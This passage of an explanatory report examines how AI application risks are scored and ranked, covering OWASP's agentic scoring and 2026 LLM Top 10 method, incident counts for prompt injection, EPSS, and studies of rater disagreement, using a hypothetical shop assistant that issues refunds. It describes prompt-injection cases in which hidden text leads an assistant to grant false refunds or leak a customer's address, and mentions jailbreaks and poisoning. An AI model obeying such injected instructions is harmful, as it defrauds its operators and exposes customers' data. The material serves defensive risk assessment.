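| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8 | 9.4 |
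| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and both are Critical, so OWASP would treat them as equal. The scores mainly move closer together. The ten examples span four severity bands under CVSS, from Low to Critical, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High.

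The examples describe particular attacks, so their scores shouldn't stand for whole categories. The goal manipulation example has the lowest score because OWASP chose a mild case, in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks. OWASP is also drafting a decision tree to use alongside the scores.

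### The limit on strong mitigations

The part of the AIVSS formula inside the outer brackets can't exceed 10. With strong mitigations, the multiplier M is 0.67, so the score can't exceed 6.7. High starts at 7, so AIVSS can't rate a flaw with strong mitigations as High, however much harm it could do. Partial mitigations cap the score at 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating.

In one of OWASP's examples, false data makes an AI agent shut off a city's water supply. The flaw scores 9.2, but strong mitigations would reduce the score to 6.1, which is Medium. A company that always postponed Medium flaws would then postpone this one. That might be right if the mitigations almost never failed, but the score doesn't show whether they would fail once every hundred years or once every five years.

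The score can also overstate a risk. A refund tool that checked every order in ordinary code would stop the kettle refund, but strong mitigations can lower the score by only a third, from 7.6 to 5.1.

OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. Its contributors agreed on the value while designing the method. OWASP calls it "a provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, teams should probably also record the score without mitigation, so that a Medium rating doesn't hide a severe flaw. OWASP also asks raters to assume mitigation is weak unless they can show that a control works under realistic attack. This is a sensible safeguard, since otherwise a manager could avoid a High rating by getting someone to describe the mitigations as strong.

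### Constraining the agent

When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises the team to constrain the agent rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. The team can reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. In the goal manipulation example, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the agent's features add 5 points. Lowering the CVSS score by one point would reduce the result by about 0.4, while lowering F by one point would reduce it by about 0.8.

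This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch fully removes. But OWASP goes too far when it says that patching alone won't materially reduce the AIVSS risk in such cases, because a complete fix would leave nothing to attack. When the flaw is gone (B = 0) and the other values are unchanged, the formula still gives 6.3, a Medium score.

The formula can also undervalue an effective control. If staff had to approve refunds above $50, the refund version's autonomy score might fall from 1 to 0.5, since the assistant would act alone only on small payments. The supplier-note flaw would then drop from 7.6 to 7.4 and stay High, although the shop expects approval to prevent 90% of its losses from false refunds. All ten factors carry equal weight, so half a point for autonomy counts the same as half a point for memory. A rater who also counted the approval step as a partial mitigation would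 get 6.1, but OWASP doesn't explain when a control should both lower the autonomy score and count as a mitigation.

Natanzi and Tang also conclude that narrower permissions and firm limits on tools usually reduce risk more reliably than extra instructions in the prompt. They recommend a review before deployment that covers, among other things, which actions are hard to reverse, what untrusted content can reach the model, and how the organisation would recover from a harmful action. The best time for the shop to do this review is before it connects the refund tool, when the approval step can still be part of the design.

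## Can the likelihood of an attack be estimated?

OWASP's rating method and the expected-loss calculation both require an estimate of likelihood, and the shop's estimates were guesses. A team that wants better estimates can ask experts, count past incidents or use a statistical forecast. OWASP combined expert opinion with incident counts to rank the 2026 LLM Top 10, and the two differed sharply on some of the risks.

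### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. Software classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort into categories, which left out 1,075, or about 14%.

The vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders see the list as a consensus product that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn. They think 25% is enough to move a category up or down a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

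OWASP probably didn't order the categories by a weighted average of their ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and outside the top ten in the incident data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the incident data on sensitive information disclosure. If that category was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have come first.

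A method that combines scores could produce the published order, because scores also reflect how far ahead a category is. In an invented example, prompt injection gets 100 points from the vote and 5 from the incidents, while disclosure gets 70 and 80. If the vote counts for 75% and the incidents for 25%, the totals are 76.25 and 72.5, and prompt injection comes first. If the vote counts for 70% and the incidents for 30%, the totals are 71.5 and 73, and disclosure comes first. The choice of weights can therefore decide which risk ranks first.

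| Category | 2025 | 2026 | Why it moved or stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | The vote outweighed the incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | The vote and the incidents agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both the vote and the incidents supported a rise |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Excessive agency overtook it |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Excessive agency overtook it |
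| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters now worry more about runaway costs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | The incidents raised it |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Two categories overtook it and one fell below it |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Two categories overtook it and one fell below it |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other categories became more urgent |

Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency three, although Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can now set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, said that output handling fell because the risks above it became more urgent, and that it hadn't become safer.

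### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. OWASP's explanation is that software now acts on what models write, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

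Misinformation also tends to rank higher in any count of incidents because it doesn't need an attacker. The high count is a good reason to check the assistant's answers, but it is little help in estimating the likelihood of an attack.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the low count doesn't show that few attackers want to use prompt injection.

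### Testing the defence effect

The explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. Security teams also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet leaks still appear in the records about as often as expected from the vote. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, it would be odd for defences to keep nearly all successful injections out of the records. OWASP could reply that the useful defences are outside the model, so an injection often succeeds but does no harm, and nobody reports it.

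The reasoning also makes the ranking hard to correct. If a high count means a risk is serious and a low count means teams are preventing it, no count could move prompt injection down the list.

At least four other explanations would produce a low count.

**Records may list the harm instead of the cause.** A diagram in OWASP's document sorts the ten categories by their role in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection as an entry point, excessive agency as an amplifier, and disclosure and misinformation as final harms. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) adds that some categories belong to more than one layer. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant reveal a stranger's address to a customer. The customer would report the leaked address, and a classifier that allowed one label per record would probably file it under disclosure rather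 than prompt injection.

The choice of databases also affects the ranking. Under the CVE rules, getting past an imperfect defence usually doesn't count as a vulnerability, so many injections never enter the main catalogue. A catalogue entry may also describe a flaw that nobody has exploited, as CIRCL's entry for REMS did. A public dataset called *genai incidents* merges AI-related entries from vulnerability databases with collections such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. A ranking based on such a mixture depends partly on how many records come from each source.

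**Victims may keep quiet.** A shop that loses $2,000 to false refunds has little reason to announce it. New laws may help a little. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. But Constantin describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere", and an assistant that the shop built for its own website isn't a product it sells.

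**Victims may not notice.** The kettle refund looks like any other refund in the logs, and nobody at the shop reads the logs anyway.

**Attackers may rarely try.** If stolen passwords are easy to get, an attacker may not bother with prompt injection.

Very different situations can therefore produce the same public count. In this invented example, both industries face 10,000 attempted injections in a year:

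| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts that succeed | 2%, or 200 | 0.2%, or 20 |
| Successes that the victim notices | 25%, or 50 | 50%, or 10 |
| Noticed attacks that the victim publishes | 10%, or 5 | 50%, or 5 |
| Published attacks filed as prompt injection | 40%, or 2 | 40%, or 2 |

Industry A has ten times as many successful attacks as industry B, but each has two in the public record.

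Researchers could tell the explanations apart with better data:

| Reason for the low count | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences work | Logs show many attempts, and far more succeed on similar systems without the defences |
| Records list the harm | People who relabel a sample of records with every step of the attack find many more injections |
| Victims keep quiet | Confidential reports to insurers or regulators contain more injections than public reports |
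| Victims don't notice | Staff miss most of the harmless test injections that a colleague plants |
| Attackers rarely try | A decoy assistant with no defences attracts few attempts |

Several of these could be true at once. OWASP was probably still right to keep prompt injection near the top, because nobody can fully prevent it and a successful injection can cause serious harm. But that is an expert judgement. The low count doesn't support it and is at most weak evidence against it.

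### From industry counts to one system

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't give the shop its own probability of attack. OWASP's data show how often each category appears in the records, but to turn that into a rate, the shop would also need to know how many AI applications were in use and for how long.

Suppose there were 100,000 applications and 300 of them had a false payment in a year. The average probability would be 0.3%. But if only 5,000 could pay out money, and 250 of the 300 incidents happened in that group, the probability would be 5% for that group and about 0.05% for the other 95,000. A team that used the average for the shop's refund version would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 17.

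Past records may also describe systems unlike current ones. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first made the list, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Few of the early applications could take harmful actions, so a low rate of such actions in the early records would be unsurprising.

The shop's own history is useful for estimating frequent events. If it sees about 100 false refunds a year, next year's number will probably be similar unless something changes. Its history hardly helps with rare events. Even if the chance of a leak were 50% a year, the shop would have a one in eight chance of going three years without one, so three years without a leak would be weak evidence that a leak is unlikely.

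An average rate can also mislead when timing matters. *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*, a note from the consulting firm Cox Associates, says in its abstract that "risk is frequency times consequence" can be too simple. For example, a break-in with a 10% chance each year happens about once a decade. A security certificate just renewed for eight years will cause an outage once every eight years if nobody replaces it in time. The outage is more frequent on average, but over the next two years the chance of a break-in is 19% and the chance of the outage is zero. If the shop plans to replace the whole assistant in two years, it should worry about the break-in.

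### Exploit prediction scores

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closer to what a risk ranking needs because, for each catalogued flaw, it estimates daily the probability that attackers somewhere will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores for free.

The developers train a statistical model on flaws whose attack history they know. The model identifies features associated with later attacks, such as published exploit code, the vendor and the type of flaw. It uses these features to score every published CVE and updates the scores as new information arrives. By contrast, CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, which helps set its patching deadlines, records only attacks that have already happened.

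The main advantage of EPSS is that people can check its scores against what attackers do. If 200 flaws each have a score of 0.02, attackers should try to exploit about four of them within 30 days. If attackers tried to exploit 40, the scores would be far too low. Nobody can check a motive score of 9 for the refund tool this way.

A team still has to be careful about what the score means:

- **It covers the whole internet.** A score of 0.9 means that someone will probably attack the flaw somewhere. The model doesn't know whether the shop's server is public or whether the shop has disabled the faulty feature.
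- **It counts attempts.** Sensors can detect attack traffic even when the attack fails, so a high score doesn't mean that the attack would succeed at the shop.
- **It covers 30 days.** If a score of 0.01 stayed the same all year, the probability of at least one month with an attempt would be about 12%. Scores often change, so this is only a rough conversion.

EPSS scores a flaw in AI software only if the flaw has a CVE identifier. The Langflow flaw and the prompt injection in REMS have one, but the weaknesses in the shop's own tools almost certainly don't. The scores could help the developer decide which third-party packages to update first, but they leave out most of the assistant's worst problems.

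The scores may also be less reliable for prompt injections that do have identifiers, because a model has few examples to learn from. Many sensors recognise an attack by a distinctive pattern in the traffic, but a prompt injection can look like an ordinary sentence. If the sensors miss these attacks, they will look rare in the model's training data. The same detection problem may affect OWASP's count.

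### Attackers who respond to defences

Forecasts based on past attacks assume that attackers will keep behaving in roughly the same way. But if a defender uses a forecast to decide what to protect, an attacker may change targets in response.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this objection about terrorism in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), which examined a formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Threat multiplied by vulnerability corresponds to likelihood in the shop's ranking.

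Threat and vulnerability may rise together, in which case the formula underestimates the likelihood of an attack. Suppose the shop adds staff approval for refunds, but in half of all weeks the staff are too busy to check properly, and fraudsters learn to recognise those weeks. Threat and vulnerability are both 0.8 in busy weeks and 0.2 in quiet weeks. Both average 0.5, so the formula gives a likelihood of 0.25, but the true average is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. If another weakness always had a threat and a vulnerability of 0.55, its likelihood would be about 0.30. With equal losses, the formula would rank that weakness above the refunds, although the refunds are the larger risk.

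The larger problem is that attackers can choose their target after the defender has spent the money. Suppose one criminal gang will attack the shop once this year, through either the refund tool or the lookup tool. A successful attack on either would earn the gang $50,000 and cost the shop the same amount. The attack would have a 60% chance of success against the refund tool and 50% against the lookup tool, so the gang prefers the refund tool. Past attacks have all been on refunds.

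The shop has $10,000 for security. Every $1,000 it spends on a tool lowers the gang's chance of success there by five percentage points.

| How the shop spends $10,000 | Success against refunds | Success against lookups | The gang attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It spends nothing | 60% | 50% | Refunds | $30,000 |
| All on refunds | 10% | 50% | Lookups | $25,000 |
| $6,000 on refunds and $4,000 on lookups | 30% | 30% | Either | $15,000 |

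If the shop spent $10,000 on the refund tool, the gang would switch to the lookup tool, and the shop would save only $5,000, half of what it spent. Splitting the money between the two tools would save $15,000. A ranking based on past attacks would still put the refund tool first, and someone using it would predict that spending the $10,000 there would reduce the expected loss from $30,000 to $5,000.

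To find the better plan, the shop has to predict the gang's best response to each plan and then choose the plan with the lowest loss. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending this approach, which Cox calls two-level optimisation.

*Game Theory in Defence Applications*, a review, describes similar advice from the researcher Vicki Bier, who thinks that putting everything into preventing the worst outcome is generally a poor strategy and suggests spreading investment across several possible targets. The review also covers a study of transport networks by Kanturska and colleagues, who spread journeys over several routes to limit the worst-case loss. Their method doesn't need the probability of an attack on each route, which helps when that probability is unknown.

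People who favour ranking can reasonably reply that a team can rank again after each fix. Once the shop had protected the refund tool, a new ranking that considered the gang's options would put the lookup tool first. This works if the shop has money left and acts before the gang does. It also requires the shop to rate what attackers could do next, because a ranking based on past incidents would still put the refund tool first.

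Many attackers won't switch to a different attack. Someone who knows how to cheat on refunds may not know how to sell stolen customer data, and an automated scan for one flaw moves on to the next website. The shop benefits in both cases, although another company may become the victim.

The choice of plan therefore depends on how many attackers would switch. If the shop spends its whole budget on securing refunds and a share *s* of attackers keep attacking refunds anyway, the expected loss is $5,000 × *s* + $25,000 × (1 − *s*). This is less than the $15,000 loss from splitting the budget when *s* is more than one half. In this example, fixing the top-ranked risk is the better plan if most attackers would stay with refunds.

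Supporters of the formula that Cox criticised have also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on a realistic scale. The objection is fair, since an example with two targets can show that a ranking sometimes fails, but not how often. The two-level method also needs estimates of what attackers want and can do, which may be as uncertain as the likelihoods it replaces. For a small organization, ranking again after every major fix is probably more practical.

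### AI and the cost of attacks

Estimates from past data also become less reliable when attacks get easier to carry out. AI can make them easier by helping attackers find flaws and automate their work, which was one of CISA's reasons for its new patching deadlines.

Some signs suggest that actual attacks are changing. The Japanese journalist 井上 (2026), in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*, reports that companies have disclosed a growing number of data leaks and other harm from cyberattacks since about the summer of 2026. Security experts from three firms compared what they knew, called the situation abnormal, and found it harder to deny than to accept that attackers were using AI. This is weaker evidence than a measured rise in AI-assisted attacks, because companies may also be detecting or disclosing a larger share of attacks. The article also covers cyberattacks in general, and attacks on AI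 applications may be a small part of those.

A drop in the cost of an attack can suddenly make it more likely. Suppose an attack on the shop takes $2,000 of skilled work and has a 5% chance of earning $20,000. The attacker would earn $1,000 on average, for a net loss of $1,000, so a sensible attacker wouldn't try. If AI reduced the cost to $200, the same attack would make an average profit of $800, and attackers would have a reason to repeat it. The shop's records might then show many such attacks after years of none.

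AI could also make it easier for attackers to switch targets. A refund fraudster who can't write a script to harvest customer data could ask a model to write one. That would lower the share of attackers who stay with refunds and strengthen the case for spreading the budget.

EPSS can adapt faster than a yearly risk review because its scores change every day. But the model is trained on past attacks, so it may underestimate the likelihood of attacks on flaws that only recently became worth exploiting. FedRAMP's default assumption that attackers can automate an exploit is a simple way to avoid waiting for data on new attacks.

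The order of a team's risks changes when AI helps with some attacks much more than others. If every likelihood doubled, every expected loss would double too, and the order would stay the same. The team should therefore ask which of its low ratings depended on an attack being slow, expensive or difficult.

The shop can then test whether a different estimate would change its decision. In the earlier comparison, staff approval for refunds saved nine times as much per dollar spent as a specialist review of outside code. If AI made a leak through a malicious package five times as likely, the saving from the review would rise from $1 to $5 per dollar. The approval step would still come first, but the shop would have a much stronger reason to find the $50,000 for the review.

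## Do risk scores tell AI risks apart, and do raters agree?

Better estimates of likelihood wouldn't help the shop's developer if every weakness still got about the same score, or if a colleague rated the same weaknesses and got a different order. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with ordinary software flaws.

### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan published an early test on AI, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 attacks on language models, eight in each of seven classes. Two classes were jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules. The others were prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, model inference and poisoning.

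Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each attack with CVSS, OWASP's rating method, SSVC and DREAD. DREAD averages five scores out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The researchers reviewed the systems' reasoning and averaged the three ratings for each factor.

They then measured how much each factor varied within a class. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The damage scores for the eight poisoning attacks were six 8s, a 7 and a 9, so the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the coefficient is 6.25%.

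For factors with named values, such as "network" or "local", they used entropy:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks with each value. Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value and 1 if they split evenly between two. Seven of the eight poisoning attacks had the same CVSS attack vector, so the entropy for that metric is 0.54. All eight had the same impact ratings, so the entropy for those is 0.

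| Method | Factors that varied little | Factors that varied more | Final ratings of the 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage (5–13%), discoverability (6–13%) | Reproducibility (7–21%) | 22 Medium, 34 High |
| CVSS | Attack vector ("network" for 55 attacks), availability ("none" for all 56) | Attack complexity | 22 Medium, 32 High, 2 Critical |
| OWASP | Motive (4–8%), opportunity (0–13%) | Loss of availability (0–83%) | 13 Medium, 29 High, 14 Critical |
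| SSVC | Exploitation (a proof of concept for 53 attacks, by the researchers' count) | Technical and safety impact, slightly | 1 Defer, 8 Scheduled, 47 Immediate |

The two largest percentages are wrong. The eight reproducibility scores for prompt injection give 14.8%, not the printed 21%. The 83% printed for loss of availability in evasion attacks should be 58%, since the scores were two 0s and six 1s. The corrected figure is still large, but only because the mean score is close to zero.

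Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish adequately between attacks on language models. The final ratings support this for SSVC, since a list on which 47 of 56 items need immediate action does little to help a team prioritize. OWASP's method did better, rating seven of the eight poisoning attacks Critical and none of the evasion attacks. The researchers measured variation only within classes of attack, so their analysis didn't count how well a factor separated one class from another.

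### Problems with the test

The main problem is that the attacks were rated without a specific deployment. Attack vector, size of the attacker group and intrusion detection all depend partly on the system being attacked. Without one, a rater has to imagine a typical online chatbot, where nearly every attack comes over the network. Factors that can't distinguish two jailbreaks may still distinguish two components of a system, as OWASP's factors did for the shop's assistant.

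The attacks may also be about equally dangerous. The researchers favoured attacks from recent papers or practical demonstrations, which probably left out many weak ones. They had no data on losses, so they couldn't tell whether the similar scores were wrong.

Models may also be unreliable raters. In a test on nine catalogued flaws that already had ratings, they matched every CVSS input for seven flaws but every SSVC input for only one. The CVSS result may overstate their accuracy, because the official ratings were public and the models may have seen them in training.

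The averages also hide large disagreements. For one jailbreak, the three models' OWASP ratings were Critical, Low and Medium. For another, they rated the CVSS confidentiality impact High, None and None, and the average was Low, a rating none of them gave. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle and makes attacks look more alike. In the first class of jailbreaks, Perplexity's OWASP scores ranged from 1.5 to 3.9, while the averages ranged only from 1.9 to 3.6.

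The review had the opposite effect at least once, when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores and the researchers asked it for distinct ones. This request is questionable because the study measures how much scores vary.

They also changed OWASP's method by leaving out loss of accountability and averaging technical and business impact. If they had used business impact alone, as OWASP prefers, all eight model extraction attacks would have been rated Critical instead of just one.

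The study is fair evidence that scoring attacks in the abstract ranks them poorly, but weak evidence about how well scoring works on the parts of a real application.

### The same flaw, different raters

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person rated four flaws from a set of eight. The researchers concentrated on three factors:

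- **Attack vector** is how close the attacker must be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent network, on the device itself or physically present.
- **User interaction** is whether someone other than the attacker has to do something.
- **Scope** is whether the damage extends beyond the security boundary of the faulty component.

They measured agreement between raters with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected from random answers. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

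| Factor | Flaw | Most common answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malicious web content in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Interception of an app's traffic | 60% network, 30% adjacent | 0.75 |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | 0.25 |
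| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five flaws | About 60% unchanged | 0.04–0.08 |

In cross-site scripting, a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim clicks a malicious link, and in the stored form, the code is stored on a page that the victim visits. Raters disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as interaction, although it does in CVSS's own examples.

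The shop's web page has a similar weakness, because it runs any code that an answer contains. Suppose the attack is easy, needs no account, and has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity. The CVSS 3.1 score then depends on the two disputed factors:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction required** | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| **No interaction** | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The official guidance for cross-site scripting leads to a score of 6.1. High severity starts at 7, so two competent raters could put the same flaw in different bands. If raters' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 23% (58% × 40%) would get both right.

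Raters were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of these raters changed the severity of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed.

These figures probably overstate how much CVSS ratings vary in general, because the researchers chose factors that experts had already called difficult. Two of the four repeated items were missing precautions, which some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. But earlier work by Holm and Afridi also found disagreement. According to Wunder and colleagues, it found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

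Survey participants' years of experience with CVSS made no difference to their accuracy. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score, much as the shop's managers adjusted the refund tool's motive score to get the rating they wanted.

### The same flaws, different scoring systems

A team's choice of scoring system can matter even more than its choice of rater. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw.

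One of their measures was Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between different systems, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

The kappa figures understate how well the scores agree, because the researchers divided most of the scales into ten equal bins and nearly every EPSS score falls in the lowest one. EPSS and CVSS also measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. The rank correlations, which don't depend on bins, were mostly weak too, though CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with EPSS and with the Exploitability Index.

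The systems also separated flaws poorly. In CVSS, 198 flaws tied for places in the top 20, so a team that asked for the 20 worst would have received about 200. EPSS had the opposite problem, with only four flaws in its top three occupied bins.

Koscinski and colleagues also criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the flaws later listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had ever scored above 0.5. This test seems too strict, because attackers will exploit some low-scoring flaws even if the scores are accurate.

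The newest comparison, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026), applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015. IronMiner is a proprietary system from Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six authors. The paper reports a high degree of disagreement among the systems and suggests combining several scores. A combined score would give the team one list, but the weights given to each score could determine which flaw came first, as they could in OWASP's mixture of votes and incidents.

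### How a matrix can rank the smaller risk higher

Converting numbers into bands causes part of the problem. A risk matrix, such as OWASP's, is a grid that combines a likelihood band and an impact band into one rating. Cox, who also criticised the formula for terrorism risk, analysed such grids in 2008.

Suppose the shop calls a yearly likelihood of 10% to 50% medium and anything above that high. It calls a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 medium. On OWASP's grid, two invented risks come out like this:

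| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of messages | 60% (high) | $12,000 (medium) | $7,200 | High |
| Leaked orders | 45% (medium) | $90,000 (medium) | $40,500 | Medium |

The leak is more than five times as large a risk, but the matrix ranks the flood higher. It would also rate both a 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing $100,000 as Medium, although the expected losses are $1,000 and $50,000.

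The errors can get worse when likely attacks do little damage and unlikely ones do a lot. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random order can then be better than the matrix. In a simpler example grid, likelihood is high above 50% and impact is high above $500,000. A risk is Low if neither is high and Medium if one is.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
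|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. A coin toss would put B above A half the time, but this matrix never does.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that the pattern may be common and that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together. The shop partly fits the pattern, since false refunds are frequent and small, while a leak of every customer's records would be rare and expensive. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined the problem using data on tainted blood and still consider matrices useful for getting people to discuss which risks are high and which are low.

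Even when a ranking is correct, working down the list may not give the best combination of fixes if their benefits are uncertain and correlated, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. Suppose two prompt filters would each save $50,000 if attackers reuse known phrases and nothing if they don't. A third control would save $45,000, but only if attackers invent new phrases. If both cases are equally likely, the filters rank first and second by average saving. Buying both filters saves either $100,000 or nothing, while buying one filter and the third control saves at least $45,000 in either case. A small shop might sensibly prefer the second plan, although its average saving is $2,500 lower.

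### Averaging scores that only show an order

Another problem with OWASP's method is that it averages scores on ordinal scales, which show which of two things is greater but not by how much. For example, OWASP gives bankruptcy a 9 and a significant effect on yearly profit a 7, but the two-point difference doesn't measure how much worse bankruptcy is.

The ranking depends on numbers that somebody picked for convenience. Suppose one weakness scores 9 for financial damage, which is OWASP's score for bankruptcy, and 1 for reputation, while another scores 7 and 4. The averages are 5 and 5.5, so the second weakness ranks first. If OWASP had given bankruptcy 20 points, the options for financial damage would be in the same order, but the first weakness would average 10.5 and rank first.

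Averaging several raters' scores on one factor has the same problem. If the number of raters is odd, the median is safer than the average because it depends only on the order of the scores. OWASP's advice to compare AIVSS scores by band has a similar benefit.

Some averages are still useful. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple scoring models can beat intuition, provided someone checks their predictions against what happens. The shop could do this for false refunds because they are frequent, but it would struggle to do it for leaks.

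### Making ratings more reliable

Broad bands reduce disagreement because raters who differ by a point will often still choose the same label. They also discard information. If the shop rated everything "urgent", its raters would agree perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing from the ratings. Raters can also still choose different labels when a score is near the edge of a band.

**Written definitions** help if people read them. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, people who consulted the CVSS documents while rating were about 0.4 standard deviations more accurate. But about 30% had never read the documents, and the guidance on hard cases is spread across several of them. The shop could put its definitions on the rating form and write "at least once a month" instead of "likely".

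A majority vote among several raters can cancel out random errors but not a shared misunderstanding. About 70% of raters chose the right attack vector for the Chrome flaw, so a majority of three independent raters would be right about 78% of the time. Only about 40% chose the right scope for cross-site scripting, so a majority of three would be right only 35% of the time. Raters therefore need to discuss their reasons and check the definitions before they vote.

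Estimating losses as ranges makes it easier to see when a ranking isn't justified. The shop might put its expected yearly loss from false refunds at $15,000 to $30,000 and from leaked records at $10,000 to $500,000. Because these ranges overlap, they don't establish which risk is larger. The developer could still add the cheap approval step right away, and narrow the estimate for leaked records before paying for a review of outside code.

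### Whether checklist auditors would agree more

A checklist avoids disagreements about likelihood, but people can still disagree on the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, CVSS users were almost evenly split on whether stored cross-site scripting requires another person to take part in the attack, a question that could be a checklist item.

Agreement probably depends more on whether the item specifies a test, such as requesting a $500 refund. The item on the lookup tool's permissions would leave less to judgement if it required the tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders.

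The shop could find out by having two people review the same items separately. It should measure their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, rather than rely on the percentage of matching answers, because auditors who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each passes 90% of the items, chance alone produces 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44. The shop could use the items they disagreed on to decide which requirements to rewrite.

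## Do rankings of single components miss combined attacks?

Two raters could agree on the score of every weakness in the support assistant and still overlook an attack that combines several of them.

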